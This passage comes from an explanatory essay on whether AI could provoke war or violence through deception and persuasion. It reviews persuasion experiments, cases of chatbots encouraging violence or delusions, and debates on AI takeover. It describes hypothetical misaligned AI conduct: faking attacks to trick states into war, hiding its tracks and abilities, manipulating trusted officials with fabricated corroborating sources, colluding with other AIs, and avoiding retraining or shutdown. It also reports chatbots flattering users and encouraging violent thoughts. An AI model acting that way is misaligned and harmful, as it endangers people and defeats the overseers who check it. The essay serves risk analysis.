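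All of this assumes that a person decides whether to launch. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) doubts that every state would keep to a rule that humans must make launch decisions. It points to "dead hand", a Soviet system for automating retaliation, and suggests that automation might appeal to weaker states that are losing ground. A state that automated its launch decisions would lose the human check that Petrov provided, and the deceiver would have to fool only a machine. Something similar could happen if officers merely approved whatever the software advised.

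Investigators might also trace the plot to its author. That could stop a war that is about to begin, and the risk of being caught could discourage a plotter from trying, though this risk would deter an AI less than a country. A small country that tricked two superpowers into war would have to fear that one of them would find out and destroy it. An AI system spread across rented servers has no cities to lose, though the prospect of being shut down might still deter it.

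Exposing the AI's deception could still stop the war, since two governments that learn they have a common enemy have a good reason to stop fighting. But the discovery might come too late, because investigators can take weeks or months to find out who was behind a cyberattack, and a superintelligence would presumably hide its tracks better than human hackers do. Johnson suggests, however, that AI systems built to detect fakes might identify one before it does serious damage, and governments would have such systems too.

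Fast and slow plots therefore each have a drawback. If the AI fakes a missile attack, leaders have little time to investigate, but the deception is exposed within the hour. If it arranges a real provocation, such as an act of sabotage that looks like a rival's work, the damage will still be there when people check. But leaders then have days to think, as India's did in 2019, and investigators have time to look for the real culprit. A superintelligence would probably do better with the slower plot, because it could keep supplying false evidence and manipulate the people assessing it.

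## How persuasive are AI systems today?

An AI system would have to be good at changing minds to manipulate the analysts or ministers who assess a crisis. Researchers have measured how persuasive today's systems are, mostly by having them argue about politics with paid participants.

In a typical experiment, volunteers rate their agreement with a policy on a scale from 0 to 100. Researchers then randomly assign them to talk to a persuader or to join a control group that chats about something harmless. Everyone rates the policy again, and the effect is the difference between the two groups, in percentage points. An effect of ten points could mean that everyone moved by ten points or that a fifth of them moved by fifty, so it doesn't mean that one person in ten changed sides.

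Some researchers instead report effects in standard deviations, which measure how widely people's views vary. If views follow a bell curve, an effect of 0.36 standard deviations would move someone from the middle of the group to ahead of about 64% of it. An effect of 0.034 would move them ahead of only about 51%.

### AI against expert persuaders

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with people who persuade professionally or competitively. Several of the researchers work at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems. The four experiments covered 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In the first three, participants discussed one of ten British policy questions by text with a partner, for a median of 14 minutes. Nobody told them whether the partner was a person or an AI.

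The researchers sought out skilled human persuaders. They ran a tournament with 1,154 entrants and invited roughly the best tenth. They hired professional canvassers, who had typically held about 10,000 such conversations. They also recruited 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, who chose the policy positions, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for a top prize of £1,000.

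| Human persuaders | Number | Effect compared with the control group | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 132 | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Best performers in the tournament | 87 | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 points | 4.1 points |

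The AI systems shifted participants' views by about 13 points. Among participants who initially opposed the policy, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a human, depending on which group the human belonged to.

For the coaching, the debaters spent eight hours with a tool that let them practise against the AI, read its instructions and see what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations. Afterwards they made about 50% more factual claims, but the improvement in their results was too small to distinguish from chance.

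Restricting the AI narrowed its lead over the human debaters more than coaching the debaters did. The AI's replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers held the AI to roughly human speed and length, it tied with the coached debaters.

The AI was probably more persuasive because it made more factual claims. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation at full speed and about 12 at human speed. Across humans and AI systems, the number of claims predicted persuasiveness very well, and better than the number of accurate claims did. Participants were also bad at noticing falsehoods. Those who heard a larger share of inaccurate claims were hardly more likely to think their partner had lied.

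This kind of advantage depends on the channel. An official reading messages at a desk could receive 300 words at once, but nobody can speak that fast in a meeting. Speech might give other advantages to an AI or to people, but these experiments tested only text.

In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The AI competed against 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for the same charity. The canvassers increased the average donation by about 7 pence relative to the control group, and the AI increased it by about 21 pence.

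Superhuman persuasion is the ability to change people's beliefs or actions more than the most persuasive humans can. AI outperformed every kind of expert tested in these experiments, which is good evidence that it has this ability in written conversations between strangers. The researchers didn't test politicians, experienced negotiators or trusted friends, any of whom might do better. Superhuman persuasion is also far from an ability to convince anyone of anything. About half of the people who opposed a policy still didn't support it after the AI argued with them.

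### Eight weeks of hidden persuasion

Outside experiments, people rarely spend fifteen minutes talking with a stranger who is trying to change their mind. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested whether a chatbot could influence people who were using it for other things.

Researchers built their own chatbot, with web search and voice, and recruited 3,160 American voters, who spent four weeks getting used to it. They randomly assigned the voters to three groups for the next eight weeks. One group's chatbot had secret instructions to argue against each user's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject could come up naturally. The other two groups had an ordinary chatbot. At the end, one of these groups had a single conversation with a chatbot that openly argued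 against each user's view.

Eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, while one open conversation moved it by 0.36, about ten times as much. In a vote on a payment of $1,500 a month, the open conversation would have shifted the result by 21 percentage points. The hidden campaign would have shifted it by about one point, an effect too small to distinguish from zero.

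One reason is that basic income seldom came up. The researchers had chosen it because it relates to jobs, money and AI, and they paid people to hold at least ten conversations a week. Even so, only a third of the treated group had encountered the subject after five weeks. The researchers then added economic news and suggested topics to the site, but 40% of the group still never saw a mention of basic income.

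### Why both results can be right

*A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) divides persuasion into two steps. A person must receive a message and then accept it. The contest with the debaters guaranteed that people received the message and measured whether they accepted it, while the hidden campaign had to achieve both steps. Velez and colleagues also reproduced the large effect of an open conversation among their own participants, so unusually stubborn participants can't explain the small effect of the hidden campaign.

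The number of people reached explains only part of the gap, though. About half of the treated group had at least one conversation in which the chatbot argued its assigned side. If those conversations had worked as well as the open one, the average effect would have been about 0.18 standard deviations. The actual effect was less than a fifth of that. The hidden arguments were also weaker. In a typical conversation where basic income came up, the sentences naming it totaled 54 words, compared with 212 in the open chat. People whose habits gave the chatbot more openings had more than twice as many of these conversations but were no more persuaded.

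Users in the treated group were also somewhat more likely to find the chatbot biased, and less willing to recommend it or keep using it. Velez and colleagues conclude that a company would find it hard to persuade its users both effectively and secretly just by changing a chatbot's instructions, but they note that it could go further, for example by training a model to persuade.

This is more reassuring about elections than about the advisory systems in Johnson's flash war between the United States and China. A voter who asks a chatbot for a recipe gives it no opening to discuss defence policy, but a commander who asks an AI system whether an attack is coming has already raised the subject and wants a detailed answer, so the first step is complete. However, commanders also have colleagues, other sources of information and reasons to check what the system tells them, which participants in a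 14-minute chat mostly lack.

### Bigger models, personal data and time

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) studied what makes some AI systems more persuasive than others. They tested 19 models on 76,977 people in Britain, using 707 political issues.

Larger models were slightly more persuasive, with each tenfold increase in the computing power used to train a model adding about 1.6 points. Later training could matter more, since two versions of GPT-4o that were thought to be the same size differed by 3.5 points. The researchers also built a second model that predicted which of at least a dozen possible replies would be most persuasive, and the chatbot sent that one. This raised the effect of a small, freely available model from about 6 points to 9, enough to match one version of GPT-4o. Someone could therefore build a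 persuasive system without having the largest model.

Personalisation added only 0.43 points on average in this study, and no method of personalisation added more than one point, although many people fear that AI will persuade by tailoring its message to each person. The models had information such as a person's age, politics and reasons for their current opinion, but not their private messages, debts or secrets. We can therefore infer little from the result about blackmail, or about a system that had known its target for years.

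Models were more persuasive when told to supply plenty of facts than when told to tell stories or appeal to values, but they were also less accurate. For one version of GPT-4o, 62% of claims were accurate under that instruction, compared with 78% under others. Yet when the researchers told a model to use invented information, it didn't become more persuasive. The falsehoods seem to be a by-product of producing so many claims, but listeners rarely catch them, which could help an AI system that was trying to deceive people.

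Most of these effects fade over weeks or months. In the *Levers* experiments, between 36% and 42% of the effect remained after a month. Chen and colleagues found that a chatbot's effect on views about immigration had shrunk by a little under half after five weeks. Hackenburg's team surveyed participants again five to ten months after its contest between AI and human experts, and the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable, nor was the effect of either the AI or the humans on donations.

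One exception is an experiment cited by Landes, Francis and Everett (2026) in *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*, in which short conversations with ChatGPT reduced belief in conspiracy theories by about 20%, with no significant fading after two months. Nobody yet knows whether frequent conversations would sustain or strengthen an effect. The hidden campaign provides a little evidence that they wouldn't, because its effect did not clearly grow over the eight weeks, but its doses were very small.

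### Getting people to act

The claim that AI could turn people against one another is about people's actions, which their opinions predict poorly. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) asked AI models to persuade 14,779 British adults to sign real petitions on subjects including nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. To sign, people had to go to a separate website and give their name and email address.

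After a conversation of about seven minutes, the share of people who signed was 12.8 percentage points higher than in the control group in one experiment and 19.7 points higher in another. These are percentages of people, not points on the agreement scale, so the second result means about 20 extra signatures for every 100 participants.

Across 15 combinations of model and instructions, the researchers found no significant link between how much the AI changed people's opinions and how much it increased petition signatures. Giving people a lot of information about the issue was among the best ways to change their minds but the least effective of eight ways to get them to sign, although it still increased signatures. The AI mostly changed the opinions of people who had disagreed with a petition, and mostly gained signatures from people who had already supported it.

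Those last results make it harder to infer danger from opinion surveys. They suggest that an AI could more easily push people into something they already half wanted to do than convert an opponent and get that person to act. If violence works the same way, the people most at risk of being persuaded would be those already close to committing it. But signing a petition requires almost nothing of the signer, and the researchers say their results may not carry over to actions with higher stakes.

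### Hostility and moral advice

The two closest experiments on hostility towards other groups concern American political parties, and both tried to reduce it. *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity* (2026) studied 753 Democrats. Some talked for ten minutes with a chatbot playing a Republican, while others debated cats versus dogs with a chatbot or played Space Invaders. Talking to the imitation Republican made people feel warmer towards Republicans. *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (2026) reports that polarisation also fell after people talked to a chatbot that defied their expectations of its party, for instance by posing as an opponent and agreeing with them.

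The same tools might also make people hate each other, but neither experiment was designed to do that, and feeling colder towards a political party is much milder than supporting violence against its members. There is even less evidence on whether these tools could increase support for war. The *Levers* experiments covered foreign policy and defence, but the main results average these issues with others such as housing and healthcare.

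Experiments on moral advice are more relevant to the question of harm. Landes and colleagues gave people everyday dilemmas, such as whether to sell a laptop to an uncle for the agreed $200 or to a stranger for $300. Participants rated a human philosopher as more trustworthy than ChatGPT, but the same advice influenced them equally whether it was attributed to the philosopher or to ChatGPT. In a second experiment, the chatbot first gave some participants nonsensical answers to their questions, such as recommending daily interpretive dance to fix a group project. Its later advice about the dilemma persuaded them as much as it persuaded participants who had received sensible answers. In a third experiment, advice without reasons was as persuasive as advice with good reasons, although absurd reasons may have made it less persuasive.

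Other researchers have used dilemmas about life and death. *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (2025) asked whether it was right to sacrifice one person to save five, and found that the chatbot's advice swayed the answers even when it gave no argument. Venerina, Koch and colleagues (2026), in *A phenomenon of AI-conformity*, put similar questions to 165 people in Russia. Some heard actors on a video call give answers that went against common moral views, and others heard the same kind of answers from what they believed was an AI. When the supposed AI explained itself, it influenced people almost as much as the unanimous group did. (The AI was a set of recordings that a researcher played.)

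*Trust in artificial moral advisors across cultures* (2026), a study of 6,896 people in 12 countries, found that participants trusted AI advisers less than human ones but still moved towards the AI's advice. They moved further when the advice appealed to duties and rules than when it weighed up consequences. Rules such as the one against killing would usually count against violence, so it might be harder for an AI to persuade people that a killing served the greater good.

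A much smaller experiment produced more worrying results. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026), 53 people discussed moral scenarios with a chatbot instructed to shift their judgments. The shifts were large, people didn't notice the attempt, and the effect was stronger two weeks later. The stronger effect is surprising because most persuasion fades, and it needs to be replicated because the experiment had so few participants. The chatbot also had no detectable effect on how severely people wanted to punish anyone, which was the part of the experiment closest to a decision to hurt somebody.

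In all these experiments, people answered questions about imaginary situations. Nobody had to carry out the choice, look at a victim or face a trial.

### Cases of violence and delusion

An ethics committee would probably not approve an experiment that tried to talk volunteers into violence. The limited evidence available comes from individual cases, many of them known through lawsuits and news reports.

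*Simulating Psychological Risks in Human-AI Interactions* (2025) lists several cases in which people planned or committed violence after using chatbots. A 21-year-old man in Britain planned to assassinate Queen Elizabeth II after forming what he considered a relationship with a chatbot on the app Replika. A court saw messages in which the chatbot encouraged the plan. In Florida, a man diagnosed with bipolar disorder and schizophrenia came to believe that a ChatGPT character was conscious and that OpenAI had killed it, and he became violent towards his father and the police.

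Other accounts are still allegations. Jezebel's *Seriously, Please Stop Using AI to Plan Your Murders* repeats claims that Google's Gemini sent a man on "missions" to real places to intercept a truck that didn't exist, and prepared him for a mass-casualty attack. He did not carry out the attack, and later died by suicide. According to Law360's *ChatGPT Murder Plot*, a lawsuit alleges that ChatGPT reinforced a North Carolina woman's delusions about her husband and then drew up a plan to kill him.

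The killer in the February 2026 mass shooting at Tumbler Ridge, Canada, had used ChatGPT. OpenAI had banned an account linked to the killer eight months earlier over concerns about violent activity, the Taipei Times reported, and the family of a badly injured girl is suing the company for not telling the police, rather than for encouraging the killer. The killer's use of ChatGPT before the shooting doesn't show that the chatbot encouraged it.

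AI companies say their chatbots discourage misuse and direct users who show signs of delusional or harmful thinking to crisis lines and other help, according to Mother Jones (2026). Chat logs show that this doesn't always happen. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) analysed 391,562 messages from 19 people whose chatbot use had gone badly wrong. More than 80% of the chatbots' messages showed signs of sycophancy, meaning flattery of and agreement with the user. About one time in three, a user who confided thoughts of violence got encouragement in reply. One user, who believed that OpenAI was committing genocide and that its employees had to die, died by suicide while exchanging messages with the chatbot.

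These logs are the best evidence of what chatbots have written to people in such a state, but they can't show how common those replies are. Many of the 19 came from a support group for people harmed by chatbots, and others had already appeared in the news. People who disclosed violent thoughts and got a sensible answer had little reason to volunteer.

### Did the chatbot cause it?

Coincidence alone would produce many cases in which a killer had used a chatbot. If 500 million people used chatbots and one in 100,000 of them killed somebody each year (both figures are invented), 5,000 chatbot users would kill somebody each year even if no chatbot had influenced anyone. Cause and effect could also run the other way, since a person who is losing touch with reality and withdrawing from friends may spend more time with a chatbot as a result.

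Psychiatrists are cautious for similar reasons. Tong, Gong and Yao (2026), in *Psychosis in the Age of Large Language Models (LLMs)*, treat "AI-induced psychosis" as a working idea rather than an established illness. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* covers seven articles on the subject, of which six were conceptual and one tested chatbots on simulated users. Shah and Morrin (2026), in *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot*, describe a man whose chatbot appeared to support his delusions and contradict medical advice, but drugs had set off his mania. People have also long had delusions about new technology. *AI psychosis is not a new threat* points out that earlier patients believed radios and televisions were sending them messages.

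Unlike a radio, a chatbot answers the person using it. Olisaeloka, Nunez and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis*, propose that a person's existing vulnerability combines with a chatbot's flattery and errors, so that each reply makes the delusion seem better founded. This is plausible, and would make the chatbot one cause among several. To test it, researchers would need to follow similar people with and without heavy chatbot use and see whether the heavy users more often became ill or violent.

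Courts face the same problem in individual cases. *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots*, published in MJLST, a law journal at the University of Minnesota, predicts that negligence and wrongful death claims will depend on causation and the facts of each case. A message can prove that a chatbot encouraged a crime, but it can't by itself prove that the person wouldn't have committed the crime otherwise.

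### From an opinion to a killing

In the strongest experiments, AI systems moved opinions by about 13 points on a 100-point scale and persuaded people to give away about 21 extra pence. Killing someone requires far more of a person, who risks prison or death, can't take the act back, and has to overcome a lifetime of being taught not to kill and usually a strong revulsion. Planning also takes time, during which the effect of a conversation may fade and a friend, doctor or police officer may step in. The experiments provide no way to convert points on an opinion scale into a probability of violence.

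These studies also cannot rule out a strong effect on a very small number of people. If chatbots led one user in a million to violence, there would be less than a 1% chance of finding such a person among the 6,923 people in the contest with human experts, but there would be about 500 among 500 million users. Average effects are therefore weak evidence about the most vulnerable people. The documented cases, despite their faults, at least involve people from that group. But a few hundred isolated attackers would be a serious crime problem and would not come close to threatening humanity.

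To start a war, an AI would need to persuade national leaders. Their opinions can lead to violence more directly than a voter's, because a president who comes to favour an air strike can order one. Leaders are also better informed than most of the study's volunteers, and the AI's lead over human persuaders was smaller among people who knew more about the issue, at 5.4 points compared with 7.0 for those who knew less. However, the study tested opinions on British domestic policy, and its volunteers had no generals advising them and no lives at stake.

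## Could a superintelligence talk people into harming one another?

Today's AI systems can out-argue world-champion debaters in writing. A superintelligence might be far more persuasive, but nobody can test a system that doesn't exist, so anyone asking whether it could talk people into violence has to extrapolate from weaker systems and from the most persuasive humans in history. The answer depends heavily on how much persuasion the argument requires.

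### Two claims with one name

In the weak form of the claim, a superintelligence is about as persuasive as the best demagogues but can talk to everybody at once. Apart from the number of conversations, this requires nothing that some human hasn't already done. In the strong form, a superintelligence can convince anyone of anything, even someone who knows that it is hostile and has every reason to refuse.

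Debates often shift between the two forms. Mowshowitz (2026), in *The three AI pills*, complains that people assume the best human persuaders are close to the limit of persuasion just because a limit must exist. Some critics ask whether an AI could win over a stranger at the first attempt using only text, which he considers an unfair test. One reader of the essay had dismissed "super persuasion" for a year and a half, thinking it meant ordinary talk that magically made people agree, until a friend pointed out that blackmail, bribery and deception count too.

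People who fear AI can make the opposite mistake by inferring too much from the evidence. The contest with the debaters supports something like the weak form of the claim, at least for written conversations. An argument that assumes an AI could persuade every guard, general and president needs much more evidence.

### The case for the weak form

In 1919 Adolf Hitler joined a party with about 55 members, and in 1933 he became dictator of Germany. Charles Manson held no office, but his followers murdered seven people over two nights in 1969 at his direction. These cases show that a person can talk others into violence on a small or an enormous scale. An AI with the same ability would have some advantages that neither man had.

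A superintelligence could work through human proxies, people who seek power in their own names with its help. Mowshowitz suggests that if an audience needed to see a face, the AI could give somebody an earpiece and tell them what to say. It could help hundreds of politicians, preachers and militia leaders at once. Most would fail, as most ambitious people do, but the AI could put more effort into those who were doing well. The proxies wouldn't have to know the AI's goals or that it had other proxies, and two of them could lead opposite sides of the same conflict.

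An AI could also wait for a crisis. In January 1917 Lenin, who had been a revolutionary for more than twenty years, told an audience in Zurich that his generation might not live to see the decisive battles. The tsar fell within two months, and Lenin was in power by the end of the year. A system that doesn't grow old could wait for a war, a depression or a wave of unemployment, perhaps caused by AI itself.

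An AI in millions of private conversations could tell each of two hostile communities that the other was arming, whereas a demagogue addressing a crowd has to tell everyone the same thing. The two communities could discover this by comparing what they had been told, but people seldom do that with neighbours they have come to fear.

The historian Yuval Noah Harari has helped popularise the idea. In *AI And The Future Of Humanity*, Harari (2023) told a conference that an AI that has mastered language doesn't need killer robots, because it can "get humans to pull the trigger". People have always been willing to kill and die for things that exist only because they believe in them. Harari thinks the most effective way to change someone's beliefs is through intimacy. In 2022 the Google engineer Blake Lemoine lost his job after announcing that the company's chatbot LaMDA had become sentient. In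 *AI has hacked the operating system of human civilization*, Harari asks what else an AI could induce people to do if it can influence them to risk their jobs for it.

Lemoine risked his own career and hurt nobody, so his case is weak evidence that an AI could talk people into violence. The beliefs that armies fight for usually took generations to spread through families, schools and places of worship. A newly invented cause would have to compete with them, so an AI would probably find it easier to inflame an old quarrel.

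Words alone rarely turn even an old quarrel into mass killing. In Rwanda in 1994, radio broadcasters urged Hutus to kill Tutsis, and at least half a million people died in about a hundred days. But soldiers, militias and local officials organised the killing and threatened people who refused. An AI trying to cause a massacre might therefore concentrate on persuading the people who could organise it.

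A superintelligence could also pay people to harm one another. In June 2025 a writer at the forecasting website Manifold invited its users to talk him into settling a bet as "yes", after promising to try hard to settle it as "no". He gave them about a one-in-five chance. After a month of arguments, jokes and threats, they succeeded, helped by about $4,000 in donations to charity. The stakes were trivial, and a few thousand dollars wouldn't be enough to start a war. But governments have for centuries paid foreign militias to fight, and an AI with enough money might do the same. A militia leader has his own aims, however, and may keep the money and do nothing.

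An AI that people already trusted might not need money or great eloquence to persuade them. *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* (2026) imagines a busy politician whose AI adviser has been right about almost everything. The AI warns that a longtime aide is secretly undermining the politician. A think tank's report, constituents' emails and the chief of staff's impressions all seem to confirm this, but each can be traced back to the same AI. The essay predicts that an AI would be able to get most people to do something slightly crazy, and argues that this would be enough, though it doesn't suggest that an AI could make people believe that one plus one is three.

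This is closer to dependence than to persuasion, and human advisers with hidden motives haven't destroyed democracy. But unlike a human adviser, an AI could also write the constituents' emails and brief the rest of the staff. Governments are already moving towards such dependence. In January 2026, according to the essay, Pete Hegseth promised to put leading AI models on every network in his department, including classified ones.

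### Would people notice and adapt?

People notice when someone is manipulating them and change how they behave, whereas an attacker can exploit a software flaw on every machine until somebody repairs it. Some sceptics therefore compare power to an efficient market, in which obvious bargains disappear because buyers take them quickly. If there were an easy way to talk oneself into power, ambitious people would already be using it and their rivals would have learnt to block it. The same thing happened on a small scale at Manifold, where each side tried harder whenever the other did.

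This is a good reason to doubt that any single trick would work for long. But revolutions are common, so the market for power is far from perfect, and it has never included a competitor with an AI's advantages. *Stuxnet, not Skynet* compares AI with the Spaniards who conquered the Aztecs. They fought ordinary battles and sieges, but a few large advantages, including better weapons and resistance to disease, were enough to collapse a delicate political balance.

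The comparison fits manipulation even better than conquest, because most of the soldiers who besieged the Aztec capital in 1521 were the Aztecs' local enemies, fighting alongside a small number of Spaniards. But the Spaniards did not have to create that hostility, and smallpox caused many of the deaths. The case shows that an outsider with an advantage can turn existing enemies against each other, but it doesn't show that an outsider could turn peaceful societies against each other.

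How well people adapt to AI manipulation would depend on how much time they had. If AI systems become more manipulative gradually, the failures and scandals of earlier, weaker systems will put people on guard. A system that hid its abilities until it was much stronger would avoid giving that warning, but it would have to get a very difficult task right with little practice.

### Intelligence and power

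As Toby Walsh wrote for the Australian Human Rights Institute, intelligence is not power, because there is too much friction in the world. His point also applies to persuasion. A minister persuaded by an AI still has to convince colleagues, find money and get officials to carry out the plan, including some whose job is largely to turn proposals down.

Mowshowitz thinks it is absurd to doubt that a superintelligence could overcome red tape. He says one could get California's high-speed railway built, but "not without incidentally taking over at least the California government". That partly concedes Walsh's point. If an AI would need to take over a government to build a railway, red tape is a real obstacle, and the argument is incomplete without an account of how the AI would take over.

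Institutions don't slow every decision equally, however. A railway needs thousands of approvals over many years, but the United States lets one person order the use of nuclear weapons because its planners feared there would be no time for a committee. In an emergency, many governments give their leaders powers they would never have in peacetime. Walsh's friction therefore protects well against a long project, but much less against a decision that a state has arranged to make in minutes.

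### Does persuasion depend on the truth?

Stafford (2025), a psychologist at the University of Sheffield, offers one of the more hopeful readings of the experiments in *Language models are persuasive*. He points out that the AI systems changed minds mainly by being civil and giving evidence, and had no "Words of Power" that could unlock a mind. If persuasion depends on evidence, then what people can come to believe depends on what someone can reasonably claim about the world. An AI that kept lying would lose people's trust, and with it the power to persuade them. In a later comment quoted in Techdirt's *AI Systems Out-Persuade Expert Humans* (2026), he adds that people can refuse to listen. The volunteers gave the AI their sincere attention, which may be more than most people give to opposing views in daily life.

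Harari is less confident that the truth has an advantage. In Noema's *AI Will Take Over Human Systems From Within*, he argues that truth takes much more work to produce than fiction, so adding more information doesn't make the truth prevail. Experiments partly support him. Listeners rarely noticed when a chatbot's claims were false, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an older Anthropic model, was better than paid human persuaders at steering quiz-takers towards both right and wrong answers.

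A bigger problem for Stafford's argument is that incitement doesn't require lies. When two communities have a history of killing each other, an AI could show each of them only the killings the other had committed, and every report could be accurate. Before a war, the most important question is often what the other side intends, and available facts seldom settle that. Stafford himself cites the religious wars of the 17th century as a reason not to dismiss new forms of persuasion lightly. Millions died in those wars, which were partly about doctrines that nobody could have confirmed or refuted.

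So the need for evidence is a serious obstacle to the strong form of the argument, because some beliefs are too plainly false to defend. It is much less of an obstacle to an AI making enemies hate each other more.

### Is there much room above the best humans?

Persuasion mattered in every generation of human evolution, because people who could win allies and partners tended to leave more children. Natural selection may therefore have brought people near the limit of what talk can achieve. Listeners also evolved to become better at resisting anyone who wanted to exploit them. Mathematics, by contrast, played little part in human evolution. This difference would fit the fact that AI has solved one of the most famous problems in mathematics but has never led a political movement.

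The limit may also be low. A careful child can play noughts and crosses perfectly, while chess rewards far more skill than any human has. Politics may offer less room for skill than chess, because so much depends on accidents and on how other people react.

But natural selection could only improve a brain that fits inside a skull and controls one voice. It also made humans exceptionally good at throwing, yet artillery throws things further. The AI easily beat the debaters at its normal speed, which shows that they had not reached the limit, but it only tied with them at human speed, which is what one would expect if people were close to the limit of what a given number of words can do. Hackenburg and colleagues found an advantage in quantity and speed, which is enough for the weak form but gives little support to the strong one.

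To get much better at persuasion, an AI would need to practise on real people, which is slow. Reading can teach a model to predict people's behaviour, but it is much less useful for learning how to change it. Hiring thousands of people to argue with is expensive, and a model that practised on other AI systems might learn tricks that work only on AI systems. One reader of Mowshowitz's essay claims that there has been no progress towards superhuman persuasion since about late 2024 because nobody can measure persuasiveness on a large scale.

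Persuasion can be measured. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) found that extra training after a model was built raised its persuasiveness by as much as 51%. Companies with popular chatbots also have records of vast numbers of conversations, including some in which users say they have changed their minds, and advertisers can see whether a message leads to a sale. All this offers practice at changing opinions and selling things, but no one can practise starting a war thousands of times. A superintelligence would have to apply what it had learnt from small acts of persuasion to a very different one.

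Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, the computer scientists behind the newsletter AI Snake Oil, made the more specific prediction in 2025 that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained humans at persuading people to act against their own self-interest. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply to them, lists their predictions about forecasting and persuasion among those that are already false or soon will be. It is too early to say that about persuasion, because people give up nothing when they change their opinion on British policy, and the AI that beat professional fundraisers got people to give away only a few more pence.

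Even if the prediction is right, it offers limited reassurance about war, because people who go to war seldom think they are acting against their own interests. They usually believe they are defending their families or country, or striking an enemy who would otherwise strike first. A manipulator would therefore try to make violence look like self-defence.

### Would rival AI systems expose the plot?

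People targeted by a manipulative AI would have AI systems too. Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, makes this objection to the *AI 2027* scenario in *My response to AI 2027* (2025). He thinks the scenario assumes that the leading AI improves rapidly while everyone else's abilities stay roughly where they are. He wants people to have AI systems of their own, which Shib Magazine's *The Warning and the Fallout* describes as programs that run on a person's own equipment and serve that person rather than a platform. Such a program could warn its owner that a message was manipulative, much as a spam filter flags junk mail.

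Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario, answers in *Vitalik's response to AI 2027* by challenging Buterin to write his own version, showing how misaligned AI systems would fail to take over after winning the trust of political and corporate leaders. Kokotajlo predicts that Buterin would get stuck explaining how people get the defensive tools. The challenge is fair, because somebody has to build those tools, and the systems most capable of building them might be misaligned.

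*Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive* adds that a second AI would have to want to expose the first and be able to. The two might instead cooperate against people. If they disagreed in front of a politician, the politician might not know which to believe, might pick a favourite, or might dismiss the disagreement as a glitch. Someone who then distrusted every AI would work more slowly than rivals who didn't. The essay still recommends having AI systems check each other. It also recommends keeping those that serve a government from sharing a large common memory, so that it is harder for copies to coordinate a lie.

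Rival systems can be useful even if they don't win every argument. A warning that makes a general wait until morning could prevent a war. The protection is weakest if the two sides in a conflict each trust only their own AI, because a warning from the enemy's system would look like propaganda. Governments would therefore need to agree in peacetime on a source of warnings that both sides would accept.

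### Can anyone engineer the right moment?

Hitler was already a powerful speaker in 1928, when his party won 2.6% of the vote. In July 1932 it won 37%. The main change was in the economy, since millions of Germans had lost their jobs. Even then he didn't win a majority, and he became chancellor because conservative politicians thought they could control him. Lenin, too, needed a crisis to take power, in his case the First World War, which he had not started. Perhaps both men rose more because of crisis than because of persuasion.

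Those who fear AI reply that luck can't be the whole explanation, because most dictators wanted power unusually badly and pursued it for years. That is true, but ambition may be like buying a lottery ticket, which is necessary for winning but doesn't make winning likely.

A better reply is that an AI would not depend on one career. If it had many proxies in different countries, one would be more likely to be in the right place when a crisis came. It could also make a crisis more likely by spreading rumours or deepening a dispute, as Lenin taught his followers to do. This approach needs less luck but creates other problems. Each proxy is another person who might talk, and a long wait is dangerous for an AI in a way it wasn't for Lenin, because its developers could retrain it, replace it with a newer model or discover what it was doing.

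### Everyone, or only a few?

In Scientific American, Vermeer lists persuasion as one of four requirements for extinction. How persuasive an AI must be depends on how many people it has to win over and whether it can choose them.

Suppose, for illustration, that an AI could talk one person in 10,000 into doing something terrible. Among 500 million chatbot users there would be 50,000 such people, and the AI could look for them. If leaders were as easy to persuade as everyone else, there would be less than a 0.1% chance that any of the nine leaders of nuclear-armed states was one of them. But leaders might be harder to persuade because they have advisers to warn them, or easier because they are used to ordering violence and some may already want a war.

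Armed forces protect their most dangerous weapons partly by requiring two people to act together. If an AI could not choose the pair, and one person's decision didn't influence the other's, its chance of persuading both would be one in 100 million. The AI would therefore do better to persuade a leader who can give them both a lawful order. The weak form might be enough if the leader was already frightened and the AI had become a trusted adviser.

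A war started in this way would very probably leave survivors. For persuasion alone to cause extinction, those survivors would have to go on killing one another after their governments and armies had collapsed, until nobody was left. However persuasive the AI was, it would also find it harder and harder to reach them, because power stations and phone networks would fail early in such a war.

An AI that wanted everyone dead would therefore have more use for a few helpers who gave it control of factories, robots and weapons. It might win them over by being useful and gradually asking for more authority, without needing to stir up hatred.

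## Why would an AI attack people it depends on?

An AI system that needed people to build its robots and run its power stations would have a strong reason to keep them alive. It would attack them only if it wanted something they would not agree to give it, and if it could survive after defeating them.

### From an ordinary goal to a conflict

An AI could harm people without hating them, as Bostrom's paperclip machine would. Stuart Russell imagines asking a superintelligent system to cure cancer as quickly as possible. Within weeks, it gives everyone tumours because that is the fastest way to test millions of possible drugs.

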